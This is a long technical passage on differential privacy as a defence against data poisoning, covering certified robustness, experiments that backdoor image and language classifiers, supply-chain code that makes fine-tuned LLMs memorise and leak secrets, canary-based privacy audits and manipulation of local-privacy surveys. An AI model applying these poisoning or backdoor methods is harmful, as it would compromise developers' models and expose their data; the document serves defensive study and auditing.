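*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2026) certifies the predictions of one ordinary model, without voting or privacy noise. It computes a region that contains every set of weights the attacker could produce. A prediction is certified if no weights in that region would change it.

In the simplest version, the region is an interval for each weight. Suppose a batch has ten records, every gradient lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker can replace one record. The attacker can change the average gradient by at most 0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight can move by at most 0.02 in the first step. The interval after the next step has to cover the effects of both the replaced record and the changes in the other records' gradients at the altered weight.

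The intervals therefore widen throughout training. After 100 steps that include the attacker's record, the weight could be off by 2 even without the second effect. In DP-SGD, by comparison, the ratio of a steady push to the noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

The intervals also overstate the danger, because they assume the worst records for each weight separately, and no single set of records is likely to be the worst for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer epochs. The bounds are looser for classifiers with many classes than for two-class classifiers or models that predict a number. A second version describes training exactly as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which gives tighter bounds but is far too slow for large networks. Relaxing the problem makes it easier to solve but loosens the bounds.

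The analysis assumes that the attacker cannot affect the order of the data, the starting weights or settings such as the learning rate. The interval version typically adds "less than a 2x runtime overhead" to ordinary training. It could also strengthen partition voting, which counts every affected part as a lost vote, because interval bounds might show that some of the models trained on those parts would still vote the same way.

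### Accuracy and computing cost

No method certifies the most records in every setting. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, private training produced the largest certificate on every dataset, but the older methods had higher medians for ResNet-18. The exact margins are unreliable because of the flawed theorem. Across the three datasets, certificates shrank quickly as the tasks got harder. The largest certificate on MNIST covered 193 changes to 60,000 images, while the largest on CIFAR-10 covered 17. With the small network on CIFAR-10, at least half the test images had no certificate for even one changed record.

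Private training takes by far the most computation. A thousand models trained for eight epochs each make 8,000 passes through the data, and each pass takes much more computation than usual because it uses 50 copies of each image. In *Provable Robustness*, each partition model trains for at most 400 epochs on its share, which adds up to at most 400 passes through the full dataset. Interval bounds need only one training run. After training, a defender still has to run all 1,000 private models, or all 100 partition models, on every input.

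Liu and colleagues suggest that their method will probably suit only systems that are particularly sensitive to attack. *Provable Robustness* gives a more optimistic assessment, because the defender can train the models in parallel and certify predictions offline. The experiments in both papers used only image classifiers with ten classes.

A language model writes text instead of choosing from ten classes, so two models rarely give exactly the same answer. A defender could have the models vote on a yes-or-no property of the output, such as whether it contains a particular shell command. This would still require training hundreds of models separately, and a single training run of VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, took 100,000 steps.

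## How poisoning attacks fare against privately trained models

A certificate must hold against the worst possible attack, so it covers only a limited number of poisoned records. Published attacks are weaker than the worst case, and private training often stops them even when they use more poisoned records than the certificate covers. Researchers disagree about why. Some credit gradient clipping, at noise levels too low for a useful ε, while others find protection at values of ε that also give meaningful privacy.

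### One poisoned record and many

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, observed that the gradients of poisoned records tend to be longer than those of clean records and to point in different directions. They used DP-SGD to reduce both differences but did not calculate ε.

The main attacker tries to make the model misclassify one chosen test input by planting a single record that looks normal and has a correct label. The victim then retrains an existing model for 50 epochs with that record included. The attacker knows the model's weights and can try up to 100 candidate records per target, and the attack counts as a success if any of them works. In the table, C is the clipping norm, σ is the noise multiplier, and the last column gives the share of the model's accuracy lost to the defence.

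| Data and model | Defence | Success without defence | Success with defence | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records), logistic regression | C = 0.1, no noise | 46.6% | 9.3% | under 10% |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | C = 4, σ = 0.01 | 46.6% | 9.0% | under 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small neural network | C = 1, no noise | not stated | 1.3% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small neural network | C = 2, σ = 0.8 | not stated | 0% | under 10% |
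| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | C = 0.1, no noise | 50% | 21% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | σ = 0.4 | 50% | 21.2% | 15% |

At σ = 0.01, one record can shift the noisy sum by 100 standard deviations, so the privacy guarantee is worthless and nearly all the protection must come from clipping. For the Fashion-MNIST run with σ = 0.8, the Gaussian approximation with Poisson sampling would give μ of about 0.56 for the retraining, or ε of about 2.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That is a respectable privacy budget, and it meaningfully bounds the effect of a single record.

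Clipping did much less against an attacker who could keep adding records. On Purchase-100, the attacker succeeded against at least 94.7% of targets at every clipping norm, although the average number of records needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding noise with σ = 0.4 cut the success rate to 7.1% and raised the number of records to 27.5, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. A small neural network with σ = 1 resisted every attack but lost 61% of its accuracy.

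Hong and colleagues also tested attacks on overall accuracy, adding 4,320 poisoned images to 10,800 clean ones. When the attacker flipped labels at random, clipping reduced the loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and noise brought no further benefit. A stronger attack reduced the accuracy of the undefended model by 17.8% and that of the model with C = 2 by 21.7%. This attack consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images, so removing duplicates would have left three poisoned images.

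Hong and colleagues trained a model with DP-SGD on clean data, then retrained it without privacy on data that included the poisoned record. The attack succeeded 16.7% of the time, about as often as when only the retraining was private (17.8%). The privacy guarantee does not cover non-private retraining, so this resistance must come from some other property of the first model.

### The choice of baseline

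Oprea and Jagielski (2021) concluded in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that differential privacy is not itself a defence. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten threes from fives, using objective perturbation, which does not clip gradients. They then replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of one test image, as an attacker would, and measured the model's loss on that image.

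They scored the defence as a ratio of two increases in loss. The numerator is the loss of the poisoned private model minus the loss of an ordinary model trained on clean data. The denominator is the increase that the same attack causes in an ordinary model. A perfect defence scores 0, and a score of 1 means the defence is no better than none.

| ε | Accuracy of private model | Median score over 100 targets |
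|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 |
| 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 |

By this measure, private training is far worse than no defence, and stricter privacy is even worse. But the numerator includes damage from the privacy noise as well as from poisoning, and the denominator is small because five records hardly affect an ordinary model trained on thousands.

Suppose poisoning raises an ordinary model's error rate on a target from 2% to 40%, and a private model's from 40% to 45%. With error rates in place of losses, the private model's score is (45 − 2)/(40 − 2) = 1.13, which is worse than the score of 1 for no defence. Yet poisoning added 38 percentage points to the ordinary model's error rate and only five to the private model's.

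The right baseline for measuring the effect of poisoning on a private model is therefore the same private training on clean data. Group privacy limits only the difference between the poisoned model and this baseline. Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this baseline, which is why their results and those of Oprea and Jagielski do not contradict each other. The 40% error rate on clean data is a result of private training, and a developer deciding whether to use the defence needs to know it too.

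This drop in accuracy can affect the inputs the defender wants to protect. Oprea and Jagielski found that the points most vulnerable to poisoning were also those that private models most often got wrong without any attack, with a correlation of −0.83 between poisoning error and private accuracy. They propose measuring such side effects with a metric called "friendly fire", the probability that the defence raises the loss on a point by more than a chosen amount. At ε = 1, the median probability of an increase above 0.1 was 28%.

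The same confound can make a defence look more effective than it is in backdoor tests. A model trained with heavy noise may show a low attack success rate because it has learned very little of anything, including the trigger.

### Four private methods against one backdoor

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, compared DP-SGD with three other methods. Their attacker adds a small patch to images of one class and labels them as another. For CIFAR-10, they trained only the final layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. With half of one class poisoned, the undefended model reached 91.2% accuracy and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time.

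They then reduced the poisoned share to 10% of the class, or about 500 of the 50,000 training images, and looked for the largest ε at which each method kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%.

| Method | Largest ε | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% | 140 s |
| PATE | no noise | 85.0% | 220 s |
| ALIBI (labels only) | 2 | 89.5% | 59 s |
| LP-2ST (labels only) | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 s |

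DP-SGD stopped the backdoor at ε = 2 and reduced accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. The group-privacy factor for 500 records is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large for the privacy guarantee to explain this result.

PATE trains many teacher models on disjoint parts of the data, and a student model learns from their votes on public images. It worked best against the backdoor when it used no noise and so was not differentially private. In the best CIFAR-10 setting, the student used only images on which at least 180 of 200 teachers agreed, which filtered out many triggered images. The protection comes from splitting the data, as in the certificates based on partition voting.

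ALIBI and LP-2ST add noise only to the labels, so their guarantee covers a change to a record's label but not to its image. This means their ε is not comparable with DP-SGD's. A backdoor attacker changes both the label and the image, so the guarantee does not bound the effect of this attack, although the noise does weaken the link between the patch and the false label.

Changing the optimiser, learning rate or clipping norm in DP-SGD could also substantially alter the attack success rate, even though these settings do not affect ε when the amount of noise is fixed. Razmi and colleagues suspect that a small learning rate combined with strong noise and tight clipping can produce a model that has barely learned ordinary images but has still learned the repetitive trigger.

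### A backdoored language model

*Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed private training as a defence against backdoors in text classifiers. The current version of *Amulet* tests this defence on a much larger model, the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B. The developers fine-tuned it with LoRA to classify sentiment in SST-2, a set of 67,349 labelled short texts. The attacker inserts the meaningless word "cf" at a random place in some texts and gives them the target label.

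The table gives the average attack success rate over five runs, with accuracy on ordinary test inputs in brackets. A model trained on clean data without privacy had an accuracy of 95.76%.

| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% (94.4%) | 1.3% (90.3%) |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% (94.2%) | 2.0% (90.1%) |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% (94.1%) | 50.2% (89.5%) |
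| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% (93.8%) | 98.6% (88.1%) |

Private training almost eliminated a backdoor that used 67 poisoned records, halved the success of one with 673, and gave no useful protection against one with 3,367. It lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. Testing only the smallest or largest backdoor would have given a misleading picture of the defence.

*Amulet* attributes this pattern to group privacy, which correctly predicts that protection weakens as the number of records grows but does not fit the measured numbers. At ε = 1, the group privacy factor for 67 records is about 10²⁹. Protection at ε = 8 should also extend to only an eighth as many records as at ε = 1, yet the success rates at the two budgets differ by less than five points in every row. The stricter budget therefore gave little extra protection while reducing accuracy more.

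*Amulet* does not report how often a private model trained on clean data puts triggered texts in the target class. With six poisoned records and ε = 1, the model misclassified nearly 10% of ordinary texts but put only 1.3% of triggered ones in the target class. If the trigger had no effect, almost all of the model's mistakes must have been on texts that belonged in the target class. Some of the apparent protection could therefore be a bias against the target label. Such a bias can't explain the fall from 98.9% to 2.0%, but the possibility makes small differences between low rates hard to interpret.

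The ONION filter, which deletes words that a language model flags as out of place, did better in the same setting. It held the success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poison count and lowered accuracy by about two points. But ONION relies on the trigger being conspicuous. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed triggers to avoid it, and 99.89% of their attacks still worked.

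### Harder fine-tuning tasks

Li and colleagues study an attack in which someone publishes a language model with malicious code, without using poisoned records. When a company fine-tunes the model, the code finds passwords and other secrets in the company's data and makes the model memorise them. The attack recovered over 98% of the secrets from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DP-SGD with ε = 4 reduced this to zero but also removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues add that the malicious code could switch DP-SGD off.

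*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested a similar threat, a base model with a backdoor that reveals the data used to fine-tune it. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 mathematics problems, DP-SGD nearly stopped the leak at ε = 4, 8 and 16. But accuracy on a mathematics test fell by between 67% and 91%, in the worst case from 14.0% to 1.2%.

In both cases, DP-SGD prevented the model from memorising the victim's own records, as it was designed to do. Neither test measures how many poisoned records it can withstand, but they do suggest that the two-point drop in *Amulet* is unusually small. Sorting texts into two classes is easier than writing solutions, and SST-2 has over 13 times as many records, so the same ε requires less noise in the average gradient.

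There is even less evidence for preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between two answers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes a gap in research on defending this training against deliberate attacks when the preference data is collected in advance. Work that combines privacy with robustness in this setting is mainly theoretical. Examples are *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), *SquareχPO* (2025) and *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), which all consider corrupted preference labels rather than a trigger planted in the text.

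A backdoor test of private preference training would also be hard to interpret at present. The privately trained model in the experiment described earlier performed barely better than guessing, so an attack could fail simply because the model had learned almost nothing.

### Clipping or noise

Oprea and Jagielski tested clipping alone, with gradient descent on the same handwritten digits. At C = 0.2, the median score was 0.24, much better than with no defence, and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. But that setting made the model less vulnerable for just 60% of targets, and tighter clipping at C = 0.05 raised the median score to 5.67. They suggest that clipping explains most of the success that others had attributed to differential privacy.

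That explanation fits the results for a single poisoned record, where Hong and colleagues needed little or no noise, but not their attacks with several records, which clipping delayed but did not stop. Razmi and colleagues also found that, at a fixed clipping norm, more noise reduced both the attack success rate and the model's accuracy.

The results in *Amulet* differ little between ε = 1 and ε = 8. Clipping might have provided most of the protection there too, or the noise at ε = 8 might already have been enough. A run with clipping and no noise would help to decide between these explanations, but *Amulet* does not include one.

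*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared memorisation in four language models, each fine-tuned normally, with clipping only, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. The training data contained secret test phrases, repeated different numbers of times. Clipping alone raised the number of repetitions some models needed to reproduce a phrase, but did not consistently prevent leaks of phrases with many copies. With DP-SGD, no model reproduced any phrase at any tested frequency, but performance fell further than with clipping alone. Backdoors also depend on repetition, so the noise in DP-SGD may protect against them too, but the experiment did not include a poisoning attack.

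Clipping alone can be enough against one or a few poisoned records, and noise probably becomes important as their number grows. However, adding enough noise sometimes makes training unstable. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the largest noise multiplier that kept federated training of a language model stable was 0.0001, which is so small that any protection has to come from clipping. Clipping and noise together still reduced the model's quality.

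### Why an attack can fail where the bound allows it

The bound for DP-SGD assumes that every poisoned gradient has the maximum length after clipping and that all poisoned gradients point in the same direction throughout training. The gradients from a trigger word and a false label are less uniform, and they shrink as the model learns the trigger. The privacy analysis also covers an attacker who sees the model after every step, while a backdoor must still be present when training ends.

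These differences can change the result greatly. In the earlier worked example, one record had μ = 0.049, so 67 records can shift the outcome by 3.3 standard deviations, which could raise a probability of 0.1% to 58%. If each record had a tenth of the effect, the shift would be 0.33 standard deviations and the probability would rise to 0.29%. The model would appear almost completely protected in a test with these weaker records, but an attacker who aligned their gradients could reach 58% with the same 67 records.

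*Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes a method for choosing which poisoned records to plant in a language model's training data. Without private training, three backdoors built this way succeeded 72%, 92% and 74% of the time, compared with 42%, 58% and 41% for the best competing selection method. Doubling the amount of clean data reduced every success rate to zero when each training step used the whole dataset. The attacks partly survived with ordinary small batches, whose randomness helped the attacker.

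In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) designed poisoning attacks that account for clipping, and used them to measure how much privacy DP-SGD actually provides. Most tests of the defence have used simpler attacks that ignore clipping and noise.

### A test protocol

A developer who wants to rely on private training beyond its proven bound can test it as follows:

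1. Before training, write down the behaviour to prevent, the number of records an attacker could plant, and the highest acceptable attack success rate and loss of accuracy.
2. Train models in three ways: normally, with clipping only, and with full DP-SGD. Tune the learning rate separately for each, using clean data.
3. Run each method on clean data and with at least four different numbers of poisoned records. Start near the smallest number that reliably works without a defence, and continue to the attacker's limit or until private training fails. Five repetitions of every combination require 75 runs.
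4. For each method, subtract the attack success rate after clean training from the rate after poisoning. Report accuracy for each class and for the inputs under attack, since an average can hide a bias against the target label.
5. Add a control for weak learning. Stop an ordinary model early, when its accuracy matches that of the private model, and attack it with the same records. If it resists equally well, the private model's resistance may come from learning less.
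6. Attack again with an adversary who knows the clipping norm, the noise multiplier and the sampling method, but not the random draws. Let him optimise his records against the private training procedure, vary the trigger and split his influence across more records.
7. Count training runs, not test inputs, when estimating how often the defence fails, because all the inputs in one run share the same model. If none of five runs produces a working backdoor, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.
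8. Publish the group-privacy bound next to the measured rates. If the bound gives no limit at the attacker's number of records, describe the result as the failure of particular attacks, and repeat the test when a stronger attack appears or the training settings change.

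## Checking whether a claimed epsilon is true

All the limits on an attacker described so far assume that the stated ε is true, but it is true only if the proof, the accounting and the code are all correct. A single coding error can remove the protection without any visible sign. A developer can look for such errors with a privacy audit, which measures how much a few records change the trained model, and the standard method is to poison the model deliberately.

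### Poisoning as a measuring tool

Jagielski and colleagues use the group-privacy inequality in reverse:

1. Take a dataset and make a second version in which k planted records replace k of the originals.
2. Train many models on each version, with fresh randomness every time.
3. Apply a yes-or-no test to every model, such as whether its loss on the planted record is below a threshold.
4. Let p₁ be the share of poisoned models that the test flags, and p₀ the share of clean ones.

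With δ = 0, p₁ can be at most e^(kε) · p₀, so

ε ≥ (1/k) · ln(p₁/p₀).

If k = 4 and the test flags 600 of 1,000 poisoned models and 100 of 1,000 clean ones, ε is at least about 0.45. If this lower bound is above the claimed ε, the claim is false. When δ is positive, the auditor solves the full group-privacy inequality for ε numerically.

The models the test does not flag can give a better bound than the flagged ones. With k = 1, p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.4, the flagged models give ln(0.8/0.4) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The unflagged shares are 0.2 and 0.6, which give ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

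The audit must also use the claim's definition of neighbouring datasets. A guarantee of ε for adding or removing one record allows up to 2ε for replacing one, so an auditor who replaces records and compares the result with ε could reject a correct program.

### How many models an audit needs

Both rates come from a limited number of models, so the auditor uses a lower confidence limit for p₁ and an upper one for p₀. In the example with 600 and 100 flagged models, the 95% limits are 56.9% and 12.0%, and the bound falls from 0.45 to 0.39.

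The number of models trained limits the epsilon an audit can demonstrate, even with a perfect test. If the test flags all 1,000 poisoned models and none of the 1,000 clean ones, the confidence limits on the true and false positive rates are 99.63% and 0.37%, and the bound for the whole group of planted records is ln(0.9963/0.0037), or about 5.6. With k = 8 records, that is 0.7 per record, so the audit could not refute a claim of ε = 1 even if the program added no noise. Planting one record avoids dividing by k, but a single record is harder to detect. Reaching a bound of 8 with one record would take about 11,000 poisoned models and 11,000 clean ones, even with a perfect test.

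Rare outcomes are especially hard to use. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) ran 1,000 trials on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4. Their simplest test flagged 1.7% of the models trained with the target record and 0.2% of those trained without it. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these rates is 2.1, but after allowing for chance they could claim only an ε of at least 0.31.

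### Planted records that survive clipping

Jagielski and colleagues first tried an ordinary backdoor, a white five-by-five-pixel square in the corner of an image. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave a bound of at most 0.11 even when they clipped gradients and added no noise, a setting with no finite proven ε.

The attack failed because it relies on large gradients. In logistic regression, a record's gradient is its input vector multiplied by a factor that depends on the model's error. Ordinary attacks increase this factor, and clipping cancels the increase.

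Their own attack, ClipBKD, makes the gradient easy to recognise instead. It uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the training inputs vary least. Honest records hardly move the model in that direction, so the effect of a planted record is noticeable even after clipping. The planted input lies in this direction, has about the same length as an ordinary input, and has the label to which an existing model assigns the lowest probability. The auditor plants k identical copies, then compares the trained model's output on this input with its output on a blank one.

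Jagielski and colleagues tested logistic regression and small neural networks on three datasets: T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and shopping records from Purchase-100. They used 500 models per side to choose the threshold and another 500 per side to measure the rates. With that many models, the bound cannot exceed 4.54 at 99% confidence. They tried one, two, four and eight planted records and reported the best result.

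The table shows their results for a neural network on Fashion-MNIST, taking the best of three clipping norms.

| Proven ε | Measured ε, fixed starting weights | Measured ε, usual random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| none (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.79 |

With fixed starting weights, the measured values are four to seven times smaller than the proven ones. A low measurement proves little, as the last row shows. With the usual random starting weights, a developer who claimed ε = 1 but forgot to add any noise would have passed this audit.

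The older method, membership inference, uses a model's loss to guess whether an ordinary record was in the training data. On Purchase-100 with a proven ε of 4, it gave a lower bound on ε of 0.04, compared with 0.46 for ClipBKD.

The clipping norm C also affected the measured ε, although the formula for ε does not include it. At a proven ε of 4 with the usual random weights, the measured ε was 0.08 for C = 0.5 and 0.54 for C = 2, while training accuracy stayed between 96% and 98%.

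### Auditing every training step

The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes an observer who sees the model after every step and may choose the planted gradients. *Adversary Instantiation* gave the auditor these powers in stages. On handwritten digits with a proven ε of 2, the strongest auditor, who also chose the whole dataset, measured an ε of almost exactly 2. Better accounting therefore cannot lower ε much against an observer with all these powers.

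In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) estimated an epsilon close to the proven value, using ordinary datasets and only two training runs. They treated each training step as a separate experiment. The auditor adds a canary, a record or gradient planted only for measurement, and checks how far the noisy gradient sum points in its direction. Their strongest canary was a gradient of length C in one coordinate and zero in all others.

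If the noise is Gaussian, the auditor can estimate μ from common outcomes and calculate how likely the rare ones are, without waiting to see them. In one test, this method needed only 1,000 observations for a tight estimate, while the general method, which doesn't assume Gaussian noise, needed 100 million. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8, the Gaussian method measured 5.80 and the general one 3.63.

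Nasr and colleagues planted bugs in a program with a claimed ε of 1.27. When the program clipped gradients after averaging them, the audit showed that ε was above 35. When it added slightly too little noise, the audit detected the error at a true ε of 1.57, while older methods missed it even when the true ε was 2.17. Because the canary took part in every step, this audit would probably miss errors in how the program forms batches, which need a separate check.

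### Finding bugs inside the code

An audit of the finished model can show that something is wrong but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks the program itself. The tool runs the code on one dataset and records the output of every noise-adding function, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset with the recorded outputs substituted. Anything that still differs between the runs, apart from the inputs to those functions, has bypassed the noise. The tool also measures the distance between those inputs in the two runs and compares it with the sensitivity declared in the code.

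They audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, stopping at the first bug in each implementation. Several would matter to a poisoner:

- SmartNoise cleaned the data before computing a covariance but then used the uncleaned version, so one extreme record could have unlimited influence.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression used only the lower limit of a feature's range to set the noise, which could set the noise to zero.
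- The MOSTLY AI engine ran two private computations on the same column but charged the budget for one.
- Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, calculated the expected batch size from the exact number of records, which is private under the add/remove relation. This leak matters mainly for small datasets.

The tool found no violation in JAX-Privacy's version of DP-SGD. It uses little enough compute to run whenever the code changes, but it detects only the errors that the chosen pair of datasets triggers. For example, the SmartNoise bug appears only when one of the datasets contains an outlier.

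### Auditing with one training run

Training thousands of models is impractical when one run costs millions of dollars. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) instead use many canaries in a single run. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and then uses the model to guess which canaries were included. The auditor may skip canaries when unsure.

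With δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4. Because the coin tosses are independent, the proof avoids the group-privacy penalty for planting many records. If 98.2% of 10,000 guesses are right, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 3.87.

On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries and saw every training step. They measured ε values of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 where the proven values were 1, 2, 4 and 8. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%.

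Even with an ideal test, this method can give a lower bound well below the true ε. In a simulation with Gaussian noise, 100,000 canaries and a true ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the best bound was 2.68. The theorem also has to cover an unlikely kind of algorithm whose δ failures are concentrated in rare runs that each reveal many canaries. This makes the bound much more sensitive to δ than it would be if the theorem only had to cover ordinary noise.

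A one-run audit with distinct canaries also measures the effect of single records, but a poisoner's records work together. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, suggest planting repeated copies of a canary to measure group effects. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on company emails and had a version of the same model write the canaries with highly random sampling. These texts are unusual enough to leave a trace but close enough to real emails for the model to learn. They planted 3,000 canaries, held back another 3,000, and compared how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each.

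Audits of privately trained language models are often too weak to test the claimed ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) audited GPT-2 models fine-tuned with ε = 4 and ε = 8. The lower bounds it obtained on ε were mostly above 1 when all the weights were trained, but not always with LoRA.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) found no measurable memorisation in a privately fine-tuned model of 410 million parameters, with up to eight copies of each canary and ε from 0.05 to 16. The paper caps memorisation at tanh(kε/2) for k copies, which is also the largest gap between p₁ and p₀ that pure differential privacy allows. For one copy, the cap is 0.46 at ε = 1 and above 0.96 for ε over 4, so a measurement near zero cannot test it at those values. Only eight of the 28 settings had a cap low enough for the experiment to detect a violation, and the experiment found none.

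### How to read a gap

The table compares audits by how much the auditor could see.

| Audit | What the auditor sees | Proven ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | every step | 8 | 5.80 |
| Steinke and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one run | every step | 8 | 3.5 |
| Nasr and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | final model | 8 | about 1.6 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, CIFAR-10 | final model, worst-case starting weights | 10 | 4.96 |

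A measured ε far below the proven one could mean that the proof is loose, that the test is weak, or that someone who sees only the final model learns less than someone who sees every training step. For DP-SGD with correct accounting, the step-by-step audits make a loose proof unlikely.

Weak tests explain much of the remaining gap between proven and measured ε. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) describes a stronger test, which examines only the final model but starts training from worst-case weights, as the proof permits. With a proven ε of 10, the test measured 4.96 on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and 6.95 on a sample of 1,000 records.

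Some of the gap may be real protection, since someone who plants documents on the web does not see the intermediate models, although participants in federated learning do. *Adversary Instantiation* noted in 2021 that there was no known way to prove a smaller ε for general deep networks when the attacker cannot see the intermediate models.

If a test measures a lower ε than the proven one, a defender should assume that the test was weak and calculate limits from the proven ε until a proof establishes the lower value. Suppose the proven ε is 8, the measured ε is 1.6, and a bad outcome has a probability of 0.1% on clean data. With one planted record, the measured ε would cap that probability at 0.5%, but the proven ε allows it to reach 99.97%, even with δ = 0.

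A high measured ε does not show that a backdoor would work, because the audit only has to detect a record, not make it do harm. Nasr and colleagues audited clipping without noise and measured an ε of at least 23.4 for one record at C = 0.1. Yet clipping alone has stopped many attacks that use a single poisoned record.

An audit can refute a claimed ε but cannot prove one, since an untested record or dataset might have a larger effect. Even a refutation can be a false alarm. If a team audits 20 correct versions of its program at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. False alarms are more likely if the team chooses the threshold using the same models that supply the final rates. The team should fix the threshold beforehand, and if an audit fails, repeat it with fresh training runs while checking the code for a bug.

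## When contributors add the noise or train locally

In the systems described so far, a trusted trainer holds the data, clips the gradients and draws the noise, so an attacker can only choose what his records contain. Other systems leave part of this work to contributors. In local differential privacy, contributors randomise their answers before sending them. In federated learning, they train on their own data and send model updates. Both methods protect contributors from a data collector they do not trust, but also let a malicious contributor skip the steps meant to limit his influence.

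Differential privacy limits an attacker who controls records if the algorithm runs as specified. An attacker who controls the code, the noise or the aggregation changes the algorithm, so the guarantee no longer applies to them.

### A survey in which some people skip the coin

In a yes/no survey with randomised response, each respondent sends her true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.1 that probability is only 52.5%, so the collector has to magnify small differences in the reports to estimate the true share. Each "yes" adds e^ε/(e^ε − 1) people to the estimated count, and each "no" subtracts 1/(e^ε − 1). For an honest respondent, these amounts average one if her true answer is "yes" and zero if it is "no".

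A malicious respondent can ignore the coin and always send "yes". Suppose a million people take part, 10% have the habit, and 10,000 of those without it want to raise the estimate.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest report is true | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| People added by one "yes" | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate, in percentage points | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Expected estimate if the attackers lie but toss the coin | 11% | 11% |
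| Expected estimate if the attackers always send "yes" | 20.5% | 11.6% |

A liar who tosses the coin adds one person to the estimated count on average, as in a survey without privacy. A liar who skips the toss adds about 1/ε people when ε is small, so stricter privacy makes this attack stronger. When a trusted collector adds noise to the total instead, stricter privacy has the opposite effect. Recruiting more respondents reduces the random error but not the attack's effect if the share of attackers stays the same.

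### Why the collector cannot correct the estimate

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that this weakness is not specific to randomised response. Their attacker picks users at random and has them all send "yes". At ε = 0.1, if the attacker controls 1% of users in an evenly split population, the collector receives as many "yes" reports on average as from an honest population in which 60% have the habit, and no analysis of the reports can reliably tell the two cases apart.

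The proof covers every locally private protocol for yes/no data in which each user sends a single message. Manipulation adds an error of order m/(εn) to the unavoidable random error of order 1/(ε√n). Robust statistics cannot remove the error from manipulation.

Questions with many possible answers are even more vulnerable. If the collector wants the frequency of each of d words, m users can distort the overall distribution by about m√d/(εn), compared with m/n if they only lie about their words. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1% of users can make the result useless. The simplest protocol, in which each user sends a randomised bit for every word, allows an error another √d times larger, or 100 times here. The most resistant protocols use public random numbers to shrink each report to a single bit.

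In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019), Cao, Jia and Gong studied attackers who want to promote particular items, such as a phishing page in a survey of browser homepages. In one protocol they attacked, each report contains one bit per item. The bit for the user's own item is 1 half the time, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). A fake user sets the target's bit to 1, then sets enough other bits at random to match the average number of 1s in an honest report.

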